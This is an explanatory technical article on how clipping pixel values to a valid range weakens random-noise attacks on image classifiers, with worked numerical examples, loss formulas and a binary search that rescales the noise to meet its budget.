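# How clipping weakens random-noise attacks on neural networks, and how searching over the noise scale corrected for it

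## Noise attacks, perturbation budgets and valid input ranges

In a noise attack, a tester adds random noise of a stated size to an input, such as a photograph, and checks whether a machine-learning model still gives the right answer. Most inputs have limits, so a pixel, for example, cannot be darker than black or brighter than white. When the noise pushes a value past a limit, the software resets the value to that limit. This is called clipping, and it removes part of the noise. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (Rauber and Bethge, 2020), a technical report from the University of Tübingen, described this loss and replaced an older trial-and-error correction with an exact calculation.

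### Inputs, norms and budgets

A classifier assigns each input to one of several classes, and it receives an image as a list of numbers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) represents an image of width w, height h and c colour channels as w·h·c values between 0 and 1. A 32×32 image with three colour channels therefore has 3,072 values. Some software uses values from 0 to 255 instead. Either interval is a valid range, the set of values an input may take.

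An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, small by some agreed measure, that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. The usual measures are norms, which turn a list of changes into a single size. Take an image of three grey pixels and change them by +0.2, −0.1 and +0.2:

- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes: 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5.
- The L2 norm is the root of the summed squares: √(0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04) = 0.3. This is ordinary straight-line distance.
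- The L∞ norm is the largest single change: 0.2.

The norm determines how an attacker can use a perturbation budget. Shirian and Vadaei (2026) explain in *Don't Waste the Noise* that an L∞ limit applies to each value separately, while an L1 limit applies to the total change, which the attacker can spread across many values or concentrate in a few. For example, an L1 limit of 0.5 allows a change of 0.5 to a single pixel, while an L∞ limit of 0.2 allows a change of up to 0.2 to every pixel.

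The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation a test allows in the chosen norm. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives examples of L∞ budgets for images with pixel values from 0 to 1. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, people can often still read the digit under noise of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, noise of 0.2 makes most images unrecognisable. At 0.5, no classifier can do better than guessing, because a change of that size can turn any image plain grey.

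The valid range is a separate condition from the budget. Shirian and Vadaei include both in their definition of the allowed perturbations, requiring the perturbed image to stay between 0 and 1 and the perturbation to stay within its budget. A noise attack applies the budget first and then clips the image to the valid range, which can weaken the noise.

### The attack step by step

Rauber and Bethge call the procedure a naive adversarial attack. The example here applies it to a three-pixel image with values (0.9, 0.5, 0.3), using an L2 budget of ε = 0.3 and a valid range from 0 to 1.

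1. Draw a noise direction δ, with one random number for each input value, from a Gaussian, uniform or similar distribution. The draw takes no account of the image or the model. Suppose it gives (2, −1, 2).
2. Compute the scale η = ε/‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the norm of the direction. Here ‖δ‖ = √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so η = 0.1.
3. Add the scaled noise ηδ = (0.2, −0.1, 0.2) to the image. The result is (1.1, 0.4, 0.5), and its first pixel is brighter than white.
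4. Clip. Each value v becomes max(0, min(1, v)), which gives (1.0, 0.4, 0.5).
5. Run the model on the clipped image and compare its answer with the correct label.

The nominal size of the noise is the norm of ηδ, before clipping. Step 2 chose η to make this 0.3. The effective size is the norm of the difference between the clipped image and the original, ‖clip(x + ηδ) − x‖. After clipping, the three pixels have moved by 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, so the effective size is √0.06, or about 0.245.

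Clipping never makes the effective size larger than the nominal one. The original value lies inside the valid range, so moving an overshooting value back to the limit also moves it closer to the original. Clipping any value lowers the L1 and L2 norms, but it can leave the L∞ norm unchanged. In the example, the L∞ norm remains 0.2 because the third pixel still changes by that much. How much clipping shrinks the noise added to a real image depends largely on how many of the image's values lie near a limit.

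### Fixed-budget and minimum-size tests

In a fixed-budget test, the tester chooses ε in advance and records whether a perturbation of that size fools the model. Robust accuracy is the share of tested inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define ideal robust accuracy as the share that stays correct under every perturbation of size at most ε. No practical attack tries every perturbation. A weak attack misses some that would have worked, so the measured robust accuracy is too high.

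In a minimum-size test, the tester looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the model and reports its size, with no preset ε. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) define a model's robustness as the average of this smallest size over many inputs, and they regard it as the most comparable measure available. Their paper, *Foolbox*, introduces a software library of attacks, and its noise attacks search for the smallest perturbation that works. Any size an attack finds is an upper bound on the true minimum, since a smaller perturbation in some other direction may also fool the model.

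Results of a minimum-size test convert easily into robust accuracy, because an input counts as robust at budget ε if the smallest perturbation found for it is larger than ε. If three images need perturbations of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, robust accuracy is two thirds at a budget of 0.3 and one third at 0.5. Finding minimum sizes with a fixed-budget attack takes more work because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, it needs a fresh run for each budget, or a binary search over budgets for each input.

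One model may be more robust at small budgets and another at large ones, so a ranking at a single ε can mislead. When Scionis and colleagues moved ε away from the reference value of a standard benchmark, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the L2 ranking. An error in the size of a perturbation can therefore change how models rank, at least where they are similarly robust.

### Why anyone uses so weak an attack

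Random noise is a poor way to fool a classifier, mostly for geometric reasons. Suppose the boundary between two classes is flat and lies a distance r from the input. A step of length t in a random direction moves the input toward the boundary by only t times the cosine of the angle between the step and the shortest route. In d dimensions that cosine is typically about 1/√d, so the noise has to be about √d times longer than the best perturbation. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved this scaling in the L2 norm, up to constants and with high probability, for flat or slightly curved boundaries, and its experiments on deep networks agreed. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to other kinds of noise.

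For an image of 3,072 values, √d is about 55. If the nearest boundary is 0.2 away, random noise needs an L2 norm of about 11 to reach it, or a typical change of 0.2 per value. The theory of Fawzi and colleagues places no limits on the inputs, but real pixel values are bounded, and a change of 0.2 will push many dark and bright pixels past black or white. So clipping cuts down the large noise needed to reach the boundary.

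Random noise is a useful baseline because it is a weak attack. An attack that uses knowledge of the model should beat one that ignores the model, and if it doesn't, either the attack is flawed or the tester ran it incorrectly. Surviving random noise is weak evidence that a model is safe. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

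Researchers also use noise to simulate faulty or imperfect sensors, without looking for the worst case. Gaussian noise is the standard model of thermal and readout noise in a camera, according to *Blind Denoiser Selection Without Noise Identification* (2026), and uniform noise approximates the rounding error from storing brightness in discrete steps. *RoHOI* (2025), a benchmark for systems that detect how people interact with objects, includes Gaussian noise for the same reason. The practice owes much to Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), who built image tests from common corruptions in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They found that a defence that attackers had already bypassed still gave substantial robustness to common perturbations, so a defence can fail against an adversary and still help against everyday disturbance.

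Sensor tests usually state the noise level as a standard deviation σ for each value. This is mostly interchangeable with a norm budget, since noise added to n values has an L2 norm of about σ√n. *ConwayNet* (2026) follows the usual protocol of scaling the image to the range from 0 to 1, adding Gaussian noise and clipping the result, with nine noise levels from 0.08 to 1.20. At the highest level, the noise pushes about two thirds of mid-grey values outside the valid range. Clipping has some physical justification here because real sensors also saturate, but the stated σ still describes the noise before clipping.

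The remaining use of random-noise attacks is to check for gradient masking. Strong attacks rely on the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the model's error changes with each input value. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most common of them, repeatedly takes small steps that increase the error and moves the result back within the budget if it goes outside. A defence masks gradients when it deprives the attacker of useful ones. Rounding the inputs, for instance, can destroy the gradient, so the attack fails and the model looks robust even though many adversarial perturbations remain.

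Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on designs that obscured their gradients. Using attacks adapted to this problem, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They also listed signs that a defence is obscuring its gradients. One sign is that randomly sampling 100,000 or more points within the perturbation budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed. Random noise can still find these examples because it does not use gradients.

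CleverHans, an early library of attacks, includes a noise attack for this purpose. Its documentation calls the method "a weak attack" and cites the 2018 paper for the advice that random search helps to identify gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues' checklist for evaluating defences has a section on common severe flaws, where they advise testing a defence against some combination of random noise, attacks without access to the model's internals and attacks transferred from another model. For special cases, they also ask for at least 10,000 draws of random noise "of the correct norm" for each example, and a comparison with attacks that have full access to the model.

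If random noise fools a model that gradient attacks could not, the gradient attacks were failing and the claim of robustness is in doubt. A failed noise attack shows little, because by the √d argument noise should fail against most models, whether or not their gradients are masked. This may be why some recent evaluations use stronger attacks that also avoid the model's own gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, and reports masking in one type of model. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) compares Square Attack, a gradient-free method, with a suite of mainly gradient-based attacks. The model was less accurate under the suite (76.63%) than under Square Attack (81.81%), as expected when gradients are informative.

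The plain noise check is still in use. In *When Normalization Selects the Sign*, Friedewald, Alla and colleagues (2026) apply it to a quantum classifier that detects tampering with power-grid measurements. For one example in each of 50 combinations of model version and random seed, they required PGD to produce a larger error than a random perturbation within the same limits. A failure would have blocked any claim of robustness for that case. All 50 passed. The check used far fewer than 10,000 draws per example, but the comparison has the same logic.

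That logic assumes that the noise reaching the model is the size the tester chose. When inputs have a bounded range, the actual size can be different.

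## How clipping shrinks a noise perturbation

Clipping acts on each input value separately, so the reduction in the perturbation's size can be calculated for each value and then added up. Unless a source is named, the sizes and percentages below are calculated from the definitions of clipping and the norms, not taken from published measurements.

### How far one value can move

Take a valid range from 0 to 1, and suppose the noise pushes a value x upward by ηδ. After clipping, the value has risen by ηδ or by 1 − x, whichever is less. If the noise pushes downward instead, the value falls by η|δ| or by x, whichever is less. The distance to the limit in the noise's direction, 1 − x or x, is the value's room. In both cases value number i moves by

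min(η|δᵢ|, roomᵢ).

Rauber and Bethge derive this expression for any valid range from a to b, and their code computes the room in one line. The effective size is the norm of these movements.

After clipping, each value moves by at most η|δᵢ|, so clipping can only shrink the noise. Raising the scale η moves the unsaturated values further, but a saturated value stays where it is. Because the valid range is bounded on both sides, every nonzero noise direction pushes some value past a limit once η is large enough.

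### A four-value example

Let the input be x = (0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4), the noise direction δ = (−1, 1, 1, −1) and the budget ε = 0.6 in the L2 norm. The direction has norm √4 = 2, so the naive scale is 0.6/2 = 0.3, which changes every value by 0.3 before clipping.

| Start | Noise | Room | Actual change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.3 | 0.1 | +0.1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.8 |
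| 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

Clipping reduces the L2 norm of the noise from 0.6 to √(0 + 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09) = √0.19, or about 0.436, so the attack loses 27% of its budget. The L1 norm falls from 1.2 to 0.7, a loss of 42%, and the L∞ norm stays at 0.3.

How much of the noise clipping removes depends on the noise's direction as well as the input. Reversing every sign gives δ = (1, −1, −1, 1), and the four values can then move by 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 before reaching a limit. None of them reaches it, so the full 0.6 of noise reaches the model. Two draws of noise with the same nominal size can therefore reach the model at different sizes, and a tester who records only ε would not see the difference.

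Clipping also changes the direction of the noise. In the first case, the perturbation left after clipping, (0, 0.1, 0.3, −0.3), points about 37 degrees away from the noise the tester drew. A larger scale can restore the lost length but not the original direction.

### Values that sit on a limit

Across thousands of random values, the differences between draws mostly average out, so the amount of noise lost to clipping is predictable. The simplest case is a value exactly on a limit, such as a black pixel. Clipping cancels the half of all draws that would push the pixel further into black, and if the noise is small compared with the range, it leaves the draws toward white unchanged. The value therefore keeps half of its expected squared change and half of its expected absolute change. This holds for Gaussian noise, uniform noise and any other noise that is equally likely to go up or down by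 a given amount.

If a share f of the values sit on a limit and the rest have ample room, clipping reduces the expected squared size of the noise to 1 − f/2 of its nominal value. The L2 size therefore falls to about √(1 − f/2) of its nominal value, and the L1 size, which involves no square root, falls to about 1 − f/2.

| Share of values on a limit (f) | L2 size that survives | L1 size that survives |
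|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 77% | 60% |
| 1 | 71% | 50% |

These figures are averages over noise draws, but a single draw comes close to them. For a completely black image of 784 pixels, the share of the noise's L2 size that survives clipping averages 71%, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

Neither formula contains the budget ε, so for values on a limit, the proportional loss is the same for tiny noise as for moderate noise. A tester therefore cannot avoid it by choosing a smaller ε.

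The row for f = 0.8 is close to MNIST. Its 28×28 images have 150 non-zero pixels on average, according to *Spatially-sparse convolutional neural networks* (2014). The other 634 of the 784 pixels, or 81%, are zero. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) also found an average of 81% after converting every pixel to pure black or white, with individual digits ranging from 75% to 90%.

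With f = 0.81, about 77% of the L2 size survives clipping, a loss of 23%. This figure is optimistic because it assumes that clipping doesn't affect the pixels in the pen strokes, many of which are white or nearly white. If every stroke pixel were fully white, every pixel in the image would be at a limit and the loss would be 29%. For small noise, a naive L2 noise attack on a typical MNIST digit should therefore lose between 23% and 29% of its budget. The corresponding L1 losses are 40% and 50%.

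### Values near a limit

Most pixels in a photograph are neither black nor white, but many are close enough to one of these limits for noise to push them outside the valid range. How much of the noise clipping removes from such a pixel depends on the pixel's distance from the limit relative to the noise's standard deviation σ.

For Gaussian noise the expected squared change has an exact formula. A value at x has room x below it and 1 − x above it, and each side contributes separately:

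expected squared change = H(x) + H(1 − x),

where, writing t for r/σ,

H(r) = σ²[Φ(t) − ½ − tφ(t)] + r²[1 − Φ(t)].

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at t, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of t. The first part of H covers draws that fit within the room r, and the second covers draws that overshoot, which clipping reduces to a move of exactly r. H is 0 when r is 0 and approaches σ²/2 as r grows, so two sides with plenty of room add up to nearly the full σ².

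The same result follows from work on camera noise by Azzari, Borges and Foi (2018), who give the exact mean and variance of a Gaussian value clipped to the range from 0 to 1. The expected squared change is the variance plus the square of the shift in the mean.

For a value with one limit nearby and the other far away, the formula gives these figures:

| Distance from the nearer limit | Squared change that survives |
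|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5σ | 59% |
| 1σ | 76% |
| 2σ | 96% |
| 3σ | over 99% |

Clipping therefore matters mainly for pixel values within about two standard deviations of a limit. These include only very dark and very bright values at σ = 0.02, but most of the range at σ = 0.2.

To estimate the effect on a whole image, suppose its pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the noise pushes a value toward a limit by a distance z, a value that starts at a distance r < z from that limit moves by only r, so its squared change falls by z² − r². Integrating over r from 0 to z gives a loss of z³ − z³/3 = ⅔z³. The average of |z|³ for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is 2√(2/π)σ³, or about 1.596σ³, so the average loss is about 1.064σ³. The average squared change without clipping would be σ², so clipping reduces the perturbation's squared size by a fraction of about 1.06σ.

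Equivalently, clipping reduces the squared size of the noise as much as it would if every value within 1.06σ of a limit sat exactly on it and all other values were too far away to be clipped. The calculation assumes a small σ because it ignores draws larger than the whole range, but it is still accurate at σ = 0.38, where it predicts a 40.4% reduction and the exact figure is 40.2%.

Noise of this strength is common in practice. ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark of corrupted photographs, includes Gaussian noise at five levels, which *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) lists as σ = 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. If pixel values were evenly spread, clipping would reduce the noise's L2 norm by about 4%, 7%, 10%, 15% and 23% at these levels. Rusak and colleagues also trained networks on noisy images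 and got the best results at a σ of about 0.5, where the reduction would be about 30%.

Pixel values in real photographs are not spread evenly over the allowed range, so the amount of noise lost to clipping varies from picture to picture. Pixels in an overexposed sky or a deep shadow are near the limits of the range, so clipping affects them more like the background of an MNIST digit. In a hazy, low-contrast scene, almost all pixels are far enough from the limits that clipping removes very little of the noise.

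### What clipping does to the character of the noise

Clipping also changes the distribution of the noise that survives. Gaussian noise averages to zero, but a black pixel can only get brighter, and on average it brightens by about 0.4σ. Azzari and colleagues note more generally that the error in a clipped image has a nonzero mean. On an all-black image, this average brightening accounts for 1/π, or almost a third, of the squared size of the surviving noise.

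On images like MNIST digits, part of the clipped noise is therefore a lightening of the background that is the same in every draw. The argument that random noise must be about √d times longer than the best perturbation assumes a random direction, so it does not apply to this part. Clipping makes the noise smaller, but it could in principle also make the noise more effective for its size if the model is sensitive to background brightness.

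Researchers who need the noise to stay Gaussian have to avoid clipping. *SATBench* (2022), a benchmark that compares people and neural networks at recognising objects under time pressure, lowered the contrast of its images to 20% before adding noise. The paper's stated reason was that clipping large noise in effect turns it into salt-and-pepper noise, in which pixels jump to black or white. If the reduced contrast is centred on mid-grey, all pixel values lie between 0.4 and 0.6, at least 0.4 from either limit, so noise with σ = 0.1 would almost never reach one. Because lowering the contrast also changes the image, the benchmark's designers tested people on full-contrast and low-contrast versions, and found no significant effect on accuracy.

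A second option is to let the model receive values outside the range. *Noisier2Noise* (2019), a paper on removing noise from images, does this to allow comparison with earlier methods, and measures its noise before clipping because that is the noise its model receives. It also notes that realistic tests should use clipped images, and that clipping distorts the noise most for pixels near the limits. Neither option suits a noise attack on an ordinary classifier, because the tester wants a valid version of the original image.

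### Why the loss depends on the norm

When many values sit on a limit, clipping shrinks L1 noise the most. The L1 size falls in direct proportion to the movement lost, while the square root in the L2 norm makes the L2 size fall less. When f, the share of values on a limit, is small, the L1 loss is f/2 and the L2 loss is about f/4. The gap is narrower for evenly spread values, because the draws that overshoot are mostly large and squaring gives large draws more weight. For these values, the L1 size falls by a fraction of about 0.63σ and the L2 size by about 0.53σ, so at σ = 0.1 the losses are roughly 6% and 5%.

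*SparseFool* (2018), an earlier paper on attacks that change only a few pixels, attributed the difference between norms to how concentrated the perturbation is. It argued that L2 and L∞ perturbations make small changes to almost every pixel, so few values leave the range and clipping has a minor effect. Attacks that search for the best L1 perturbation make large changes to a few pixels, and clipping those changes can make the attack fail. In the paper's test, an L1 attack fooled the model on only 13% of images after clipping.

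That argument concerns perturbations optimised against a model and applies only partly to random noise. Random L1 noise is spread across every value, so it avoids the worst of the L1 problem. But random noise has to be much larger than an optimised perturbation to fool the model, so the change to each value is often not small. On an image with a black background, even very small changes lose a fixed share of their size. The claim that clipping is minor in L2 is therefore reasonable for small perturbations of mid-toned photographs but wrong for MNIST.

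The L∞ norm behaves differently because it measures only the largest change. The noise keeps its full L∞ size if at least one value that was due to move by the maximum has room to do so. Suppose each value moves up or down at random by exactly ε, with ε no larger than 0.5. Every value between 0 and 1 is at least 0.5 away from one of the two limits, so it has at least a 50% chance of moving in a direction with enough room. The chance that all n values lack room is therefore at most 1 in 2ⁿ. This limit is 1 in 8 for three values, but practically zero for the 3,072 values of a small colour image.

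Clipping can slightly reduce the L∞ norm of noise whose magnitude varies from value to value. The largest draw may fall on an image value that has no room to move in that direction, which leaves a slightly smaller draw as the maximum. For an all-black image of 3,072 values, the typical L∞ loss is about 0.03% with uniform noise and about 5% with Gaussian noise, because the few largest Gaussian draws lie further apart.

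Foolbox, an attack library introduced in 2017, now offers its L2 noise attacks with and without a correction for clipping. It offers its L∞ noise attack only without the correction. The documentation doesn't explain why, but clipping would leave almost nothing to correct in the L∞ attack.

Clipping can weaken an L∞ attack without reducing the L∞ size of its noise. On a black image, uniform L∞ noise still reaches its full nominal size, but half the pixels do not change, so the disturbance is much weaker than on a mid-grey image with the same ε. A larger scale cannot correct this within the rules of the test, because it would push the pixels that can still change past the limit. In L1 and L2, the limit applies to the total change, so larger changes to some values can make up for the clipping of others.

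### The ceiling on effective size

Increasing the noise scale can make up for clipping only while some values are still unclipped. Once every value has reached the bound of its allowed range, a larger scale changes nothing, and the effective size is at its maximum for that noise direction. In the L2 norm, this maximum is the square root of the sum of the squared distances from each original value to the bound it was pushed toward.

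In the four-value example, the rooms are 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, so the ceiling is √(0 + 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.16) = √0.42, or about 0.648. The last value saturates at a scale of 0.5. Noise in this direction can therefore reach the budget of 0.6, although the naive scale misses it. No scale in this direction can reach 0.7. In the reverse direction, the ceiling is about 1.56.

For large images the ceiling depends mainly on brightness. A value at x has room x or 1 − x with equal probability, so its average squared room is (x² + (1 − x)²)/2, which equals ¼ + (x − ½)². This is smallest for mid-grey and largest at the two limits:

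- In a mid-grey image every value has room of exactly 0.5 in both directions, so the ceiling is 0.5√n for every noise direction that moves all n values.
- If pixel values are spread evenly, the average squared room is 1/3 and the ceiling is about √(n/3), or 0.58√n.
- In a black image about half the values have room of 1 and the others have none, so the ceiling is about √(n/2), or 0.71√n.

Black images thus lose the most at small scales and have the highest ceiling at large ones.

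A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so these ceilings are about 27.7, 32.0 and 39.2. All are well below the largest possible L2 distance between two such images, which is the distance from solid black to solid white, √n or 55.43. *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (2024) gives this figure as the largest norm a CIFAR-10 image can have. Random noise cannot move a black image that far because about half of the noise values are negative, and clipping sets the resulting pixel values back to zero.

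The ceiling also restricts which models random noise can fool. Random noise typically needs a size of about r√n to reach a flat class boundary at L2 distance r, but clipping limits the noise on a mid-grey image to 0.5√n. By this rough estimate, typical random noise can't reach a boundary more than 0.5 away, even though a well-aimed perturbation of size 0.5 would be barely visible in an image of thousands of pixels.

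Published noise sizes are close enough to the ceiling for it to matter. Rusak and colleagues measured the median L2 size of Gaussian noise needed to fool the image classifier ResNet50, counting only perturbed images that stayed within the valid range. It was 39.0 for the standard network and 136.7 for one trained against noise designed to mislead it. At the usual input size of 224×224 pixels in three colours, √n is about 388, so the ceiling is about 194 for a mid-grey image and 224 for one with evenly spread values. For an evenly spread image, the noise needs a nominal size of about 41 to reach an effective size of 39, and about 200 to reach 137, so the gap between nominal and effective size grows as the model becomes more robust.

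At the ceiling, every value that the noise pushed up is at 1 and every value it pushed down is at 0, so one noise direction turns all images into the same random pattern. If the model assigns that pattern to an image's correct class, noise along that direction may fail to fool the model at any scale. Rusak and colleagues allow for such failures by recording an infinite size for any image that the model classifies correctly at every L2 distance, which they can do because they report a median rather than a mean.

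Below the ceiling, a larger scale can make up for the size lost to clipping. In the L1 and L2 norms, the effective size rises smoothly with the scale until the last value saturates, so each budget below the ceiling corresponds to exactly one scale. If clipping would change any value at scale ε/‖δ‖, the required scale is larger by an amount that depends on the image and the noise draw.

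## Binary search over the noise scale

A tester can partly make up for clipping by measuring the effective size of the noise and enlarging the scale in proportion. If only three quarters of the intended size reaches the model, for example, the tester multiplies the scale by 4/3. The noise usually still falls short, because the larger scale causes more values to be clipped. Rauber and Bethge point out that the correction is therefore iterative and can be done with a binary search over the scale. The search requires only the input and the noise, so a tester can finish it before running the model.

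### Repeated rescaling

In the four-value example, the rooms are 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the budget is 0.6, and every component of the noise direction is 1 or −1. Each value therefore moves by the scale or by its room, whichever is smaller. The naive scale of 0.3 gives an effective size of 0.436, and multiplying the scale by 0.6/0.436 raises it to 0.413.

If every movement had grown in proportion, the size would now be 0.6. But the value that started at 0.9 had already used its room of 0.1, and the value that started at 0.4 stops after moving 0.4. Only the value that started at 0.5 moves by the full 0.413, so the effective size is 0.584. The tester can repeat the correction as often as necessary:

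η ← η · ε / (effective size)

| Corrections so far | Scale | Effective size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.436 |
| 1 | 0.413 | 0.584 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.592 |
| 3 | 0.430 | 0.596 |

The exact scale is √0.19, or about 0.436. (The effective size in the top row is also √0.19, which is a coincidence.)

Each correction raises the scale toward its exact value, T, without passing it. The starting scale ε/‖δ‖ is at most T because clipping only shrinks the noise. At scale η, a value's movement divided by the scale is min(|δᵢ|, roomᵢ/η), which never increases as η rises. The ratio of effective size to scale therefore never increases either, and since it equals ε/T at T, it is at least ε/T at any smaller scale. The corrected scale is ε divided by this ratio, so it is at most T. It is also larger than the previous scale, because the effective size was still below ε.

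Near the correct scale, each correction multiplies the remaining error by the saturated values' share of the squared L2 norm. In the example, they contribute 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17 out of 0.36, so each correction leaves about 47% of the error. If they contributed 90%, it would take about 22 corrections to reduce the error tenfold.

Pixels already at the limit in the direction of the noise don't slow the process, because they contribute nothing at any scale. If an image is purely black and white, and the noise is too small to carry any pixel across the whole range, the effective size of the noise is proportional to its scale and a single correction is exact. MNIST digits come close to this case, but photographs with many nearly black or nearly white pixels don't, because those pixels can move a little before clipping stops them.

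Repeated rescaling works, and on the four-value example it is slightly faster than binary search. But its speed depends on the image and the noise draw, so the tester can't tell in advance how many corrections it will take to reach a given accuracy. Binary search halves the uncertainty at every step for any image.

### The search step by step

Binary search starts with an interval that must contain the exact scale, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half that still contains the answer.

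```
size(η):
    return norm(clip(x + η·δ) − x)

find_scale(x, δ, ε, k):
    low  ← 0
    high ← largest roomᵢ / |δᵢ| among all i with δᵢ ≠ 0
    if size(high) < ε:
        stop: this direction cannot reach the budget
    repeat k times:
        mid ← (low + high) / 2
        if size(mid) ≤ ε:
            low ← mid
        else:
            high ← mid
    return low
```

The search starts `high` at the scale where the last value saturates, which is 0.5 in the four-value example, so the answer cannot be larger than `high`. Starting `low` at the naive scale instead of 0 would narrow the first interval.

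The loop stops after a fixed number of halvings, k. A tester could instead stop once high − low falls below a tolerance, or once the effective size is close enough to ε.

Returning `low` keeps the noise within the budget, because the loop only moves `low` to a scale whose effective size is at most ε. The effective size at `high` may be slightly more than ε, which would break the rules of a fixed-budget test, since a model fooled by that noise may still be robust at ε. Noise at `low` may be slightly smaller than the budget allows, which makes the attack slightly weaker.

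### Why the search works

The search relies on the effective size changing continuously with the scale η and never falling as η rises. Each value moves by min(η|δᵢ|, roomᵢ), which grows linearly with η until it reaches roomᵢ and then stays constant. The effective size is the norm of these movements, and this norm is continuous and cannot fall when every movement stays the same or grows.

The effective size is 0 at scale 0 and equals the ceiling at the starting value of `high`. It varies continuously with the scale, so it reaches every budget between 0 and the ceiling. The loop keeps the effective size at most ε at `low` and at least ε at `high`, so a scale that gives exactly ε always lies between them.

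The second property allows the loop to discard half the interval at each step. If the size at the midpoint is above ε, every larger scale also gives a size above ε, so the loop can discard the upper half. If the size is at or below ε, no smaller scale gives a larger size, so it can discard the lower half. As the interval shrinks towards a point, the size at both ends approaches ε because the size is continuous in the scale.

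Below the ceiling, only one scale meets the budget exactly in the L1 and L2 norms, but in the L∞ norm a range of scales can. For example, if the noise direction is (2, 1) and the two values can move by 0.2 and 0.5 before clipping, the largest movement is 0.2 at every scale from 0.1 to 0.2, so all these scales meet a budget of 0.2. Because the search tests whether the size is "at most ε" rather than "less than ε", it converges to the largest of them, which moves the second value furthest.

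### A trace of the example

Starting from [0, 0.5], the first four halvings go as follows.

| Interval | Midpoint | Effective size | Compared with 0.6 | New interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5] | 0.25 | 0.367 | too small | [0.25, 0.5] |
| [0.25, 0.5] | 0.375 | 0.540 | too small | [0.375, 0.5] |
| [0.375, 0.5] | 0.4375 | 0.601 | too large | [0.375, 0.4375] |
| [0.375, 0.4375] | 0.40625 | 0.579 | too small | [0.40625, 0.4375] |

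The interval is narrowing toward η ≈ 0.436. If the search stopped here, it would return 0.40625 and leave 3.5% of the budget unused, compared with 27% at the naive scale. After ten halvings it returns about 0.4355, which gives an effective size of 0.5998.

### Accuracy and cost

Each halving cuts the interval in two, so after k halvings the returned scale is within (starting width)/2ᵏ of the exact one. Changing the scale by some amount changes the effective size by at most ‖δ‖ times that amount. The noise therefore falls short of the budget by at most

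‖δ‖ · (starting width) / 2ᵏ.

In the example, this bound after k halvings is 2 × 0.5/2ᵏ, or 1/2ᵏ. It is below 0.001 after ten halvings and below one millionth after 20. The actual shortfall after ten halvings is about 0.00025.

If a tester accepts a range of sizes, a standard result limits the number of halvings needed. When the acceptable scales fill a fraction Δ of the starting interval, binary search finds one in at most log₂(1/Δ) steps, rounded up. *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods* (2021), a paper on automatic control, states this result for any function that never decreases. In the four-value example, if any size from 0.594 to 0.6 is acceptable, the acceptable scales run from about 0.4276 to 0.4359, or 1.7% of the interval. The bound is then six steps, and the sixth midpoint, 0.4297, is the first to fall in the range.

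The same paper bounds the number of tries needed for functions that may rise and fall, where the search has to try points at random. This bound grows with 1/Δ rather than with log(1/Δ). For the same 1.7% target, a 99% chance of success would take about 280 tries.

Each step of the binary search requires one pass over the input to scale the noise, add it, clip the result and measure the difference. Twenty steps on a 224×224 colour photograph process about three million values in total, which is little work compared with running a deep network. The search doesn't query the model, so a fixed-budget attack still needs only one query per noise draw.

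Rauber and Bethge call the binary search "slow and non-differentiable". The passes must run one after another because each midpoint depends on the previous comparison. The delay hardly matters for a single noise draw, but evaluating one image with 10,000 draws would take 200,000 passes.

Binary search also causes a problem when researchers train a model through the rescaling step, because training follows gradients and the search result has no useful gradient. A small change in the budget usually leaves the result unchanged and occasionally makes it jump. After four halvings from [0, 0.5], the example search returns 0.40625 for every budget from 0.579 to just under 0.601. Rusak and colleagues trained a small network to generate the most harmful noise of a fixed L2 size, so they had a reason to use the exact calculation instead.

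### Where the search can go wrong

No scale can meet a budget above the ceiling. Without the check on size(high), the search would fail without any warning. Every midpoint would pass the test, `low` would climb towards `high`, and the search would return a scale that looks normal. With a budget of 0.7 in the four-value example, the scale would approach 0.5 and the size would approach 0.648, about 7% short. Repeated rescaling fails more visibly because the scale grows without limit, eventually by a factor of 1.08 at every step.

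The tester can then reasonably keep the largest noise the direction allows, provided the results record its actual size. Drawing a new direction may also help, since the reversed direction in the example has a ceiling of about 1.56. But discarding every draw that falls short favours directions with higher ceilings, so the remaining noise no longer follows the original distribution.

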